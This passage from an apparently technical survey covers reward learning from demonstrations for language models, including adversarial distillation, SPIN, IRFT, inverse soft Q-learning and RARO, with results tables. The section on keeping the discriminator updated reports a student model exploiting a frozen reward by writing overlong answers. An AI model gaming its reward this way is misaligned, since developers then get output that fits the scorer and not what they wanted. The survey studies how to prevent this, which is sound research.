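These results seem to contradict Sun and van der Schaar, who found that separating demonstrations from SFT samples produced the worst reward. Zeng and colleagues used the same kind of pairs in their first round. The difference in tests may explain this. Best-of-50 selects the response with the highest score, so a small misplaced preference in the reward model can decide the outcome. RewardBench uses pairs that nobody selected to exploit this reward model, so the same weakness may not show up. The larger models may also have helped, but neither paper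 tests these explanations.

Zeng and colleagues also examine how much a finite number of demonstrations says about the expert. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and C. With n demonstrations, the average reward in the dataset then differs from the expert's true average by at most

C √[ln(2/δ) / (2n)]

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, this is about 1.4% of the reward range. Their own bound is looser because it includes the reference model's log-probabilities, which can be very large for long responses but are the same for every reward. Both bounds apply to a reward chosen before looking at the data. Training instead picks the reward that fits these particular demonstrations best, so its error on new ones may be considerably larger.

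### Learning from a proprietary model's text

The expert is often a stronger language model that developers can use but not inspect. Distillation trains a smaller student model to reproduce such a teacher. If developers have access to the teacher's probabilities, they can use them to evaluate every token the student writes. Proprietary models typically return only text, and distilling from text alone is called black-box distillation. *SODA* (2026) describes SFT on the teacher's responses as the usual approach.

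Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, instead used a discriminator to score the student's own responses, a method they call generative adversarial distillation (GAD). The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added layer that outputs one score per response. It learns from pairs of teacher and student responses with the Bradley–Terry loss and keeps learning throughout training. The student learns from the scores through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and makes those with above-average scores more likely.

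The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, which answered 200,000 prompts from users of a public chatbot site. Ye and colleagues trained five students for three passes through the data. SFT used all three passes for imitation, while GAD used one for imitation and two for adversarial training. GPT-4o scored the students' answers against reference answers it had written. The table gives the results on 500 held-out prompts from the same source and the average score over three other sets of instructions.

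| Student | Same source: before | SFT | GAD | Other sets: before | SFT | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

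GAD did better than SFT in every case. On the other instruction sets, SFT barely improved the Qwen models, while GAD improved them by about 1.5 to 2 points. People also compared the outputs of three student models. In almost all of these comparisons, GAD won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time.

The automatic scores probably overstate the students' abilities. The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7 on the first test and 49.8 on the others, less than the 14-billion-parameter student. It is more likely that GPT-4o's scores don't distinguish between good answers at this level than that the student surpassed its teacher. Ye and colleagues also saved a version of each model every 50 steps and reported the one with the highest GPT-4o score whose responses were not too long. Selecting versions by the reported score makes all the trained models look better, especially those trained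 with methods whose results fluctuate more. GAD also used more computation than SFT because it had to generate responses and train a second model.

Ye and colleagues attribute GAD's advantage to the student concentrating on some of the teacher's likely outputs instead of trying to cover them all. In a toy experiment, the teacher's distribution over ten outputs had several separate peaks, while the student could produce only a single bell-shaped peak. SFT made the student spread its probability over all the outputs, while GAD made it concentrate on peaks it could reproduce.

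On real prompts, the 14-billion-parameter student trained with SFT shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the GAD student did, but GPT-4o gave it a lower score. The GAD student's higher score evidently did not come from copying the teacher's phrases. This is somewhat reassuring about source detection, because a discriminator that relied mainly on phrases would have pushed the GAD student to copy them more closely.

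### Keeping the discriminator up to date

In another experiment, Ye and colleagues tested a reward model that stops learning. They trained a student with SFT, trained a discriminator for two passes on that student's responses, and then froze the discriminator. After about 300 steps of reinforcement learning, the student exploited the frozen reward by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far from the teacher's style. When the discriminator kept learning, training remained stable for thousands of steps.

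A frozen discriminator has only learned to separate the teacher from the original student. If the teacher's answers are usually longer, longer answers score higher, and nothing in the training data shows that an answer can be too long. A continually updated discriminator is soon trained on overlong answers from the student and learns to score them lower. RFT also uses a frozen reward, so it relies on the KL penalty and limited training to keep the model from exploiting flaws in the reward.

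Updating the discriminator works only if neither model becomes too much stronger than the other. Ye and colleagues therefore start with a warm-up pass that trains the student by SFT and the discriminator on pairs. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, leaving out the student's warm-up lowered the score on the first test from 50.8 to 49.7. They suggest that the discriminator could then recognise the student's answers too easily. Leaving out the discriminator's warm-up lowered the score to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 of SFT.

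The choice of loss also mattered. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 48.9 with the Bradley–Terry loss, 47.9 with the ordinary classification loss, and 47.5 with SFT. In theory, both losses lead to the same ranking of responses to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss may have done better because it compares two responses to the same prompt, so the discriminator does not have to learn how scores should differ between prompts.

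*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) defines black-box on-policy distillation partly by its use of feedback on the current student's responses, which excludes SFT and preference optimisation on fixed pairs. Some methods get this feedback from a discriminator, but according to *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), others ask the teacher for scores in words or build a list of criteria for each prompt.

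*Persistent Negatives* keeps the discriminator but adds earlier student responses to its training data, much as Cai and colleagues do with their replay buffer. The student still learns only from new responses. The earlier responses are meant to make the reward more stable, since a discriminator trained only on recent responses can change its scores whenever the student changes.

Old responses also change the student's target. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, and an early student gave A 40% and B 60%. The student now matches the teacher exactly, but half of the discriminator's student examples still come from the early version, so 60% of them are A and 40% are B. The ideal scores are therefore log(0.8/0.6) = 0.29 for A and log(0.2/0.4) = −0.69 for B, which push the student further towards A even though it already matches the teacher. If the early examples kept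 their half share and there were no KL penalty, the student would eventually stop giving B. The bias shrinks if the stored responses become more like the teacher's during training, so a developer has to replace old responses quickly enough to limit the bias but slowly enough to keep the reward stable.

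## Rewards contained in the policy itself

A developer who trains a separate reward model has to store it and update it as the policy changes. Several methods avoid this by computing the reward from the policy's probabilities. They invert the formula for the optimal policy to calculate, from a policy and a reference model, the reward for which that policy is optimal.

### Solving the formula for the reward

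Taking the logarithm of π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x) and solving for r gives

r(x,y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward. Computing it requires only the probability of the response under each of the two models. Nobody can compute the second term, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

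r(x,y) − r(x,y′) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − β log [π(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x)]

In the professor's email example with β = 1, a reward of 2 for the polite reply and 0 for the rude one raised the probability of the polite reply from 20% to 64.9%. The implicit rewards are log(0.649/0.2) = 1.18 and log(0.351/0.8) = −0.82. Each is lower than the original reward by log Z = 0.82, so the gap between them is still 2.

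Rafailov and colleagues obtained DPO by substituting this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss for preference labels. The same substitution works when the preferred response is a demonstration and the rejected one is a sample from the policy.

### Self-play fine-tuning

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) derives such a method, SPIN, from a game. Each round trains a scoring function f to score demonstrations above samples from the current policy, π_t. The next policy maximises its average score under f, with a KL penalty of strength β for departing from π_t, so it is proportional to π_t exp(f/β).

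Chen and colleagues allow only scoring functions of the form f = β log(π/π_t), where π is a language model. Putting this f into the solution gives back π. The best scoring function therefore already contains the next policy, and no reinforcement learning step is necessary. For a demonstration y and a sample y′, the loss is

−log σ(β log [π(y|x) / π_t(y|x)] − β log [π(y′|x) / π_t(y′|x)])

Each round has three steps:

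1. The current policy π_t writes a response to each prompt in the demonstration data.
2. Training starts from a copy of π_t and adjusts this copy, π, to reduce the loss on the resulting pairs.
3. The trained copy becomes π_{t+1}, which provides both the samples and the reference for the next round.

If the gap is the difference inside σ, a training step moves the policy's parameters in the direction

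β σ(−gap) (∇log π(y|x) − ∇log π(y′|x))

SFT would use only ∇log π(y|x). At the start of each round, π equals π_t, so every gap is zero and every pair has the same weight. The sample term then averages to zero because probabilities sum to one: Σ π ∇log π = Σ ∇π = 0. The first step of each round therefore has the same average direction as an SFT step. The two methods diverge only as π moves away from π_t, when the sample term starts to push π further from π_t.

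The reference has to change along with the samples, because a fixed reference would pull a policy that already matched the expert back to the initial model. With π_t as the reference, such a policy continues to match the expert.

Chen and colleagues prove that when π_t = p_E, no change to the policy can lower the loss, for any convex, decreasing loss. The two responses in a pair are then equally likely to appear in either order, so gaps of g and −g are equally likely, and the average of a convex loss over g and −g is never lower than its value at zero. Chen and colleagues also prove that if π_t differs from p_E, some change to the policy lowers the loss for some value of β, provided that a language model can match the expert.

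Whether training actually reaches the expert depends on β. Chen and colleagues show that a round trained to completion gives

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) [p_E(y|x) / π_t(y|x)]^(1/β)

Chen and colleagues conclude that SPIN naturally converges to the expert. But according to its update formula, each round multiplies the error log(π_t/p_E) by 1 − 1/β, up to a constant for each prompt. With β = 1 the error disappears in one round, and with β = 5 it shrinks by a fifth per round. If β is below 0.5, the error changes sign and grows. With β = 0.1, which they used in three of their four rounds, it would grow ninefold each round. Their training probably worked because it used small steps and ended long before the loss reached its minimum. SPIN may therefore be sensitive to how long each round lasts, which is one possible reason it collapsed in the second round of Zeng and colleagues' comparison.

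### Four rounds of SPIN

Chen and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already trained with SFT on UltraChat200k, a set of 200,000 dialogues generated by OpenAI models. They used 50,000 of its prompts and took the first reply in each dialogue as the demonstration. From the second round on, they also reused the previous round's samples. They made two passes through the pairs in each round and kept β at 0.1 until the last round, when they raised it to 5. The table includes the same starting model after another pass of SFT, and after DPO on about 62,000 preference labels from GPT-4.

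| Model | Average of six benchmarks | School mathematics | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 | 5.94 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 | 6.46 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 | 6.65 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 | 6.78 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 | – |
| Another pass of SFT | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 | – |
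| DPO on preference labels | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 | – |

SPIN improved the model using the same data on which further SFT made it worse. More than three quarters of the gain came from school mathematics and TruthfulQA, while broad knowledge, measured by MMLU, declined slightly. SPIN did better than DPO from the second round on, but running DPO after the fourth round raised the average score further, to 64.05. DPO's preference labels evidently contained something that SPIN had not learned from the demonstrations. The four rounds took about 36 hours on eight A100 processors, with only six hours spent generating samples.

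One of Chen and colleagues' examples suggests that some of the change is only in style. The prompt is about how economic growth in the English town of Horsham compares with that of nearby towns. In the demonstration, the expert admits to having no current data and refers the user to official statistics. After three rounds, the model's answer also begins with a disclaimer that it lacks recent data, but then quotes growth forecasts to one decimal place and attributes them to a PwC report.

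### Drawing samples more often

Li and colleagues arrive at almost the same algorithm from maximum likelihood in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*. Putting the implicit reward into the gradient of the log-likelihood gives

E[∇log π(y|x)] for y from p_E − E[∇log π(y′|x)] for y′ from π

Their Implicit Reward-learning Fine-Tune (IRFT) uses this gradient to train a single model, and they estimate that it needs only as much memory as SFT. In practice, they pass the difference between the two implicit rewards through the same logistic loss as SPIN. They describe SPIN as the special case in which the policy generates its samples only once. IRFT can regenerate the samples several times during the same number of passes through the data.

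They tested this on the same 7-billion-parameter starting model and 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations. In their evaluation, the starting model averaged 59.48 on the six benchmarks.

| New samples | After two passes | After four passes |
|---|---|---|
| Once every two passes (SPIN) | 60.32 | 61.02 |
| Five times every two passes | 60.71 | 61.03 |
| Eight times every two passes | 59.85 | 60.25 |

Refreshing the samples more often brought no consistent benefit. The differences were also small on a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. The average was 37.27 after SFT, 37.35 after the first round of SPIN, and 37.69 with the best IRFT setting.

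The gradient suggests a reason. If the policy generated a new response at every step, the second average would be zero, as it is at the start of a SPIN round, leaving only the SFT gradient plus noise. IRFT can differ from SFT on average only because its samples become outdated or because the logistic loss weights pairs unequally. An explicit reward model has its own parameters, so the second average in its gradient does not vanish in this way.

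### Inverse soft Q-learning for text

SPIN and IRFT still spend time generating samples. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) uses a method that can work without generating any. The method is a version of inverse soft Q-learning, which Garg and others introduced in 2021.

To choose a token, a language model first computes a number for each token in its vocabulary, called a logit. It then exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum to get probabilities. Inverse soft Q-learning interprets the logit of token a after prefix s as Q(s,a), the soft value of adding that token. The soft value of the prefix itself is V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), so log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Here the policy maximises reward plus entropy, without a reference model. If s′ is the prefix after adding a, the reward for that token is

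r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γV(s′) = V(s) + log π(a|s) − γV(s′)

where the discount factor γ is at most 1 and the value after the end of the response is zero.

Any set of logits therefore defines a reward together with the policy that is optimal for it. A developer can adjust the logits directly and never has to solve a reinforcement learning problem for a candidate reward. Wulfmeier and colleagues minimise the following loss, averaged over the tokens of the demonstrations:

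−log π(a|s) + λ [V(s) + log π(a|s) − γV(s′)]²

The first term is the SFT loss. The second is a temporal-difference penalty, so called because it compares values at successive steps. The expression in brackets is the token's reward, so the penalty favours small rewards that still explain the expert's text. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary SFT.

The method can run on fixed data because it replaces log Z(x) with the value of the prompt, V(x), which the model's logits provide directly. With γ = 1, V(x) also equals the sum of V(s) − V(s′) along any complete response, because the intermediate values cancel and the last one is zero. Either the demonstrations or the policy's own samples can therefore supply these differences.

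The penalty makes the policy more varied than the expert. If the expert gives A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%, and each response is a single token, SFT would match these percentages. With λ = 0.5, the loss is lowest when the policy gives A about 54% of the time, B 28% and C 18%. This is because the penalty for a single token is zero only if V(x) = −log π(a|x), and one value of V(x) can satisfy this for all three responses only if they are equally probable.

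### Performance and diversity

Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters on news summaries and school mathematics. They also fine-tuned a small PaLM 2 model on mathematics, summaries of online posts and 285 million English–German translation examples. Inverse soft Q-learning performed slightly better than SFT on the T5 tasks and produced noticeably more varied text, as measured by how much a model's outputs overlap with one another. Adding an entropy bonus to SFT also increased variety, but with a larger loss in performance.

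In the translation experiment, with the value of λ that did best on validation data, inverse soft Q-learning had a BLEU score of 34.6 on the test set, compared with 32.3 for SFT. The score varied little with λ, ranging from 33.7 to 35.7 for values between 0.05 and 1. On small subsets of the news data, SFT got worse as training continued, while inverse soft Q-learning did not.

An update took 196 milliseconds on the smallest T5 model, compared with 189 for SFT, and 1,355 on the largest, compared with 1,031. Generating samples would have added 443 milliseconds on the smallest model and 1,823 on the largest. Wulfmeier and colleagues also tried a version that applies the penalty to some of the policy's own samples. On school mathematics, it made the outputs more diverse but hardly more accurate. On translation, the setting that did best on validation data scored 34.5 on the test set, no better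 than without samples.

They explain this with a toy problem in which an agent's moves go wrong 10% of the time. Training on its own behaviour raised the agent's success rate by more than 11% when it could return to the correct path after a mistake, but the difference was within the margin of error when it could not. A language model that generates one response is closer to the second case, since it cannot delete a token. SequenceMatch, an earlier application of inverse soft Q-learning to text, therefore gives the model a backspace token.

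Using the model's own samples mattered more for the extracted reward. Wulfmeier and colleagues added up the token rewards of each generated response and calculated the rank correlation between this total and a standard measure of the response's quality. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. The version that used the model's own samples achieved 0.64 for summaries of online posts, 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for school mathematics. For models trained with SFT, the correlations were −0.05, −0.05 and −0.02.

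These correlations are calculated across responses to different prompts, which makes them hard to interpret. With γ = 1, the token rewards of a complete response add up to log π(y|x) + V(x). For a single prompt, V(x) is constant, so the reward ranks responses by their probability under the policy. Some of the correlation may therefore come from differences in how easy the prompts are rather than in how good the responses are.

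The formula also helps explain the results for SFT. Adding the same number to every logit after a prefix changes V(s) but leaves the token probabilities and the SFT loss unchanged. SFT therefore does not determine V(x), and an arbitrary V(x) can hide any relation between reward and quality across prompts. The temporal-difference penalty constrains these values.

### Rewards in models trained only by imitation

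Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) nevertheless argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that every language model trained by ordinary next-token prediction already contains a powerful, general-purpose reward, which they call the endogenous reward. They prove that it is equivalent to a reward learned by offline IRL, which uses a fixed dataset. In their experiments, they score whole responses, often with models already trained to follow instructions, and test how well the rewards transfer between domains.

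*LC-ERD* (2026) applies the idea to reasoning and includes a similar proof. Because next-token training and offline IRL have the same optimal solutions, the paper treats the logits as soft Q-values and calculates a reward from them. But adding any constant to all the logits at a prefix gives another optimal solution. These constants change the rewards of individual tokens and comparisons between prompts. They do not change comparisons between complete responses to the same prompt, but those reduce to comparing log-probabilities. For a pretrained model, a high log-probability means that a text is typical of its training documents, which does not make it a good answer.

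The equivalence alone also gives no reason to expect improvement from training on this reward. If the objective includes the same entropy term as the theory, then for each prompt it is, up to a constant,

E_π[log π_SFT(y|x)] + H(π) = −KL(π || π_SFT)

The best policy is therefore π_SFT, the model that supplied the reward. To get a different policy, a developer has to change the objective. For example, reducing the weight of the entropy term favours responses to which π_SFT already assigns high probability.

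Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, change the reward instead. They first show that SFT is a special case of inverse soft Q-learning, with γ = 1 and no extra penalty on the reward. It follows that log π_SFT(a|s) equals the token's reward plus V(s′) − V(s). Adding such a difference in values does not change which policy is best, so they can use log-probabilities as token rewards without estimating V. Log-probabilities are never positive, however, so a policy can raise its total by writing less. To counteract this, they subtract the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through SFT:

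r̂(s,a) = log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_half(a|s)

This reward measures how much the second half of SFT raised the probability of a token. Li, Vu and colleagues illustrate it with a problem about a worker who earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times as much for five hours of overtime. They altered a correct solution so that it multiplied by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The wrong digit received a low reward and most other tokens kept about the same reward as before, which helps locate the error in a way that a single score for the whole solution could not.

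Their algorithm starts from the SFT model and makes each sampled token more or less likely according to the rewards from that token onwards. They trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations from Open-Orca, a dataset with synthetic expert responses, and used the same prompts for reinforcement learning. They report that the algorithm consistently improved on SFT in four tests of instruction following, and that it matched or outperformed SPIN and another method based on self-generated responses.

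The reward has the same form as the one Sun and van der Schaar tested, but with the halfway checkpoint in place of the initial model. Training on it therefore also amplifies the changes SFT was making, including any undesirable ones.

The theory in *Beyond Imitation* offers little protection against this. One theorem bounds the error in the reward by the error in the policy, but it requires a strongly convex penalty on rewards, and the equivalence with SFT assumes no extra penalty. Another result guarantees that the true reward rises by at least the gain in the learned reward minus 2H times the largest error for any token, where H is the maximum length in tokens. If H is 500 and the largest error is only 0.01, the guaranteed rise is 10 less than the gain in the learned reward.

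### What a separate scorer provides

Sun and van der Schaar argue that only reward models allow outputs to be optimised at inference time, for example by filtering out poor responses. Implicit rewards can also rank candidates, but computing them requires two full language models, whereas a separate reward model can be much smaller than the policy.

SPIN discards its reward during training. If a round does not change the policy, that round's implicit reward is zero for every response. To recover a reward for the whole run, a developer has to keep the initial model and calculate β log(π_final/π_initial), which is the sum of the rewards from all rounds if β stays the same.

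Explicit and implicit rewards also use the network differently. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) explains that a language model turns the text so far into a hidden representation, a list of numbers, then multiplies it by a matrix to get a logit for each possible next token. An explicit reward model usually reads one score from the representation of the finished response. An implicit reward adds up changes in the log-probabilities of specific tokens. "Sorry for the delay" and "I apologize for being late" can therefore receive very different implicit rewards just because SFT made one wording more common.

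In *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, Liang, Li and colleagues use a model's hidden representations to check whether an answer is correct. They think confidence scores based on token probabilities are often miscalibrated, and warn that reward models that read the text can respond to style. A model trained by imitation may therefore contain useful information about quality that its token probabilities do not express.

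A separate reward model also lets a developer find faults, such as the poor safety scores in Zeng and colleagues' experiment, before the policy learns from it. With SPIN or IRFT, every update to the reward also updates the policy, so a developer can find such a fault only after the policy has started to learn it.

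## Learning to reason from answers without a verifier

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers usually train this ability by reinforcement learning with a verifier, a program or rule that checks whether an answer is correct. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. No program can check a financial analysis or a poem in this way, but people have written plenty of both, which developers can use as demonstrations. They usually contain only the finished answer, not the reasoning that led to it.

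### Summing over hidden reasoning

In the puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A demonstration might consist of the numbers 19, 11, 48 and 6, the target 24, and the answer 48/(19 − (11 + 6)). It omits the failed attempts that came before. If the policy writes a reasoning trace z and then an answer a, the probability of the answer is a sum over every possible trace:

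π(a|x) = Σ π(z|x) π(a|x,z)

SFT on the answers avoids this sum by training the policy to answer immediately, without reasoning. The implicit rewards of the previous section don't help either, because computing β log(π/π_ref) for an answer requires the same sum under both models.

Sampling traces gives a poor estimate of an answer's probability when useful traces are rare. Suppose the policy writes a useful trace 10% of the time, and gives the expert's answer with probability 90% after a useful trace and 1% otherwise. The answer's total probability is 9.9%, but there is a 43% chance that none of eight sampled traces is useful, in which case the estimate is only 1%.

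*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) avoids the problem by rewarding each trace according to how probable it makes the expert's answer. In the example, a useful trace gets a reward of 0.9 and any other gets 0.01. The average reward is exactly π(a|x), so raising it raises the likelihood of the demonstration. *DARL* (2026) describes such rewards as relying on the model's confidence in the reference answer. They work less well when a question has many good answers, because a trace that leads to a different correct expression or a different good poem may get almost no reward.

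Cai and colleagues learn a reward r(x,a) that depends only on the question and the answer. Computing the gradient for this reward requires samples of the policy's answers but not their probabilities, so a program can sample a reasoning trace and an answer from the policy, then discard the trace.

The reward still trains the reasoning, because reinforcement learning updates the whole response. With a KL penalty on the trace and answer together, the optimal policy is

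π(z,a|x) = π_ref(z,a|x) exp(r(x,a)/β) / Z(x)

Summing this over all traces gives the usual formula for the answer. The traces that lead to each answer keep the same relative frequencies as under π_ref. Ideal training therefore makes traces that tend to end in good answers more common, but it does not make sound reasoning more common relative to a lucky guess that ends in the same answer.

### A critic that compares two answers

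Cai and colleagues call their method Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO). It replaces the discriminator with a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In the simpler version mentioned earlier, the critic classifies single answers, and the reward r(x,a) is the probability that it labels the answer "expert".

This probability is also a sum over hidden traces, in this case the critic's. To avoid computing this sum, Cai and colleagues train the critic by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. On average, this moves the critic in the direction of the maximum-likelihood gradient. The policy receives a reward of 1 when the critic attributes the policy's answer to the expert.

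This version has the instability described earlier, because the critic does no better than chance once the policy matches the expert. Two identical correct answers can then receive rewards of 1 and 0, and reinforcement learning updates the policy as if the first were better.

RARO therefore gives the critic both answers to the same question. The critic names the one it attributes to the expert or declares a tie. For Countdown and mathematics, the rewards are:

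| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Names the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Names the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

A critic that maximises its reward declares a tie whenever it gives each answer less than a 55% chance of being the expert's. A policy answer that matches the expert's then gets a steady reward of 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1. For poems, the critic's reward for a tie is only 0.5, so declaring one is no better than guessing.

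A single language model plays both roles, with different prompts. Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each question, and the critic compares each answer with the expert's.
2. The critic also judges pairs for its own training, half from the current batch and half from the replay buffer of past answers.
3. One GRPO update trains the model on both sets of rewards, with a small KL penalty.

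Without the buffer, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and eventually the critic output only ties, which gave the policy nothing to learn from.

Cai and colleagues also adjusted the share of each update that trains the critic, using half for Countdown, two thirds for poetry and eight ninths for mathematics. Sharing one model keeps the extra time per step moderate. A step took 15% longer than with a verifier on Countdown and 32% longer on mathematics, but RARO also needed more steps because the critic had to learn its task first.

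### Puzzles, mathematics and poems

Cai and colleagues started from Qwen2.5 models trained to follow instructions but not specifically to reason. For Countdown, GPT-5 provided solutions to about 131,000 puzzles, each with four numbers and the target 24. For mathematics, they used the final answers, without the reasoning, to the roughly 103,000 problems in DeepMath. For poetry, they took about 40,000 published poems and had GPT-5 write a prompt for each. The policy could use up to 2,048 tokens for reasoning.

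GPT-5 also judged the poems for literary quality and how well they followed the prompt. It scored each poem individually, with scores converted to a 0–100 scale, and separately chose between the policy's poem and the expert's. The table compares RARO with the other methods.

| Training | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Poetry score, 7B | Wins against expert poems, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
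| Starting model | 2.0% | 29.6% | 44.2% | 54.0 | 1.2% |
| SFT on answers | 40.7% | 35.7% | 42.3% | 65.4 | 5.9% |
| SFT with added explanations | 12.5% | 34.5% | 48.6% | 57.7 | 5.1% |
| Repeated DPO | 40.4% | 33.0% | 36.9% | 66.5 | 5.1% |
| Likelihood of expert's answer | 2.2% | 37.7% | 49.3% | 55.4 | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 41.3% | 57.5% | 77.3 | 25.0% |
| Verifier | 57.7% | 50.9% | 66.2% | – | – |

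RARO beat the best other method without a verifier by 13.7 percentage points on Countdown and by 19.1 points in win rate against expert poems. On DeepMath, its advantage grew with model size, from 3.6 points at 1.5B to 6.0 at 3B and 8.2 at 7B. The reported standard deviations are about 2 points per score, so the 1.5B difference could be due to chance, but the 7B difference is less likely to be.

SFT is a weak competitor here because it teaches the model to answer without reasoning. At 7B it even lowered the DeepMath score. Methods that keep the reasoning are a fairer comparison. In the third row, the starting model wrote an explanation for each expert answer before SFT, and these may have been poor. In the fifth row, the reward was the likelihood of the expert's answer. This did fairly well on mathematics but hardly changed the results on puzzles and poems, where many different answers are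 good. One version of this reward also gave the same minimum value to any log-probability below −10. Almost every poem falls below that threshold, so all traces would have earned the same reward.

RARO improved the starting model 94% as much as the verifier did on Countdown, and 55% to 60% as much on DeepMath, depending on model size. The policy learned to solve Countdown by trial and error. In one puzzle, with the numbers 19, 11, 48 and 6, it found the answer on its twentieth attempt, after trying 48/(19 − 6) + 11 three times.

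This search takes tokens, and with only 256 for reasoning, RARO solved 33.1% of puzzles, fewer than SFT. The model trained with 2,048 tokens solved 61.3% when it could use 4,096.

Cai and colleagues chose the version of each model that did best on validation problems. For mathematics, this presumably meant checking answers, so the experiments needed a verifier to decide when to stop, though not to train the policy. A developer without a verifier would need some other test. Which version is chosen matters most for poetry, where the validation score rose overall but fluctuated during training.

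Removing parts of RARO lowered the score of the 1.5B model on DeepMath:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| Critic receives single answers | 36.9% |
| Critic does not reason | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

The first two differences are small compared with the uncertainty, although Cai and colleagues consider every component essential. The critic's reasoning clearly mattered more. Without it, the critic always declared a tie, and the policy did about as well as after SFT.

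Even with reasoning, the critic ended up declaring a tie about 70% of the time. The final 1.5B policy solved only 41% of the test problems. Unless it did much better on its training problems, many of these ties must have given 0.6 to a wrong answer. This may be one reason RARO remained well behind the verifier on mathematics.

### Scoring the steps of expert reasoning

Some datasets do contain the expert's reasoning, which makes it possible to learn a reward for individual steps. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) trains a critic that estimates, at each token, the probability D that the reasoning so far is good. The reward is log D − log(1 − D).

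A critic that learned to tell expert traces from policy traces could rely on style. Fanconi and colleagues therefore also count a policy trace as good if its final answer agrees with the expert's. The bad examples are policy traces with other answers and expert traces with deliberate errors, such as a changed number or a plus sign in place of a minus. The good and bad examples then both include text from the expert and the policy, so the critic cannot separate them by authorship alone.

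Three versions of the reward were compared. The sparse version scores only the last token, the interval version scores every fifteenth token, and the dense version scores every token. The table gives the average accuracy of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on school mathematics (GSM8K), a harder version of MMLU (MMLU-Pro), and medical questions (MedReason).

| Training | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MedReason |
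|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on expert traces | 71.1% | 49.7% | 70.8% |
| Sparse reward | 85.6% | 49.1% | 71.2% |
| Interval reward | 78.1% | 46.9% | 70.6% |
| Dense reward | 64.2% | 45.6% | 71.2% |
| Verifier of final answers | 88.0% | 53.0% | 74.6% |

Fanconi and colleagues report that the best version of their reward beat SFT in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. On average, the gains were large only in school mathematics. The dense reward was unstable, and one model's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 38.4%, compared with 70.1% after SFT.

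The experiment does not show whether feedback on each step helps a policy learn. Fanconi and colleagues average the token rewards of each trace, and the policy update then treats every token in the trace alike. A trace with one bad step gets a lower average, but the update does not single out that step.

The method is described as free of verifiers, but it compares the policy's final answer with the expert's, which is how a verifier for school mathematics works. Without this comparison, accuracy in a test with a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 56% to 31%. Training with a verifier also produced a better policy than training with the learned reward in all nine combinations tested. If a developer can compare final answers, rewarding the policy for matching the expert's answer is simpler and worked better in these tests.

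The learned reward can also score traces for new questions when no expert answer is available. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 traces improved accuracy in 26 of 27 cases. The largest gain, 17.4 points, came from the model whose accuracy had fallen to 38.4%, but that model still did worse than SFT. Rewards trained on one dataset also helped to choose among answers to questions from another.

Fanconi and colleagues tested whether the dense reward could locate mistakes by changing one number or operator in a correct solution and finding the largest drop in reward from one token to the next. For the three critics, the largest drop was within one token of the error in 48%, 66% and 62% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. But the critics had trained on the same kinds of artificial error, so they may do worse on mistakes that models make naturally.

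### Combining a discriminator with a verifier

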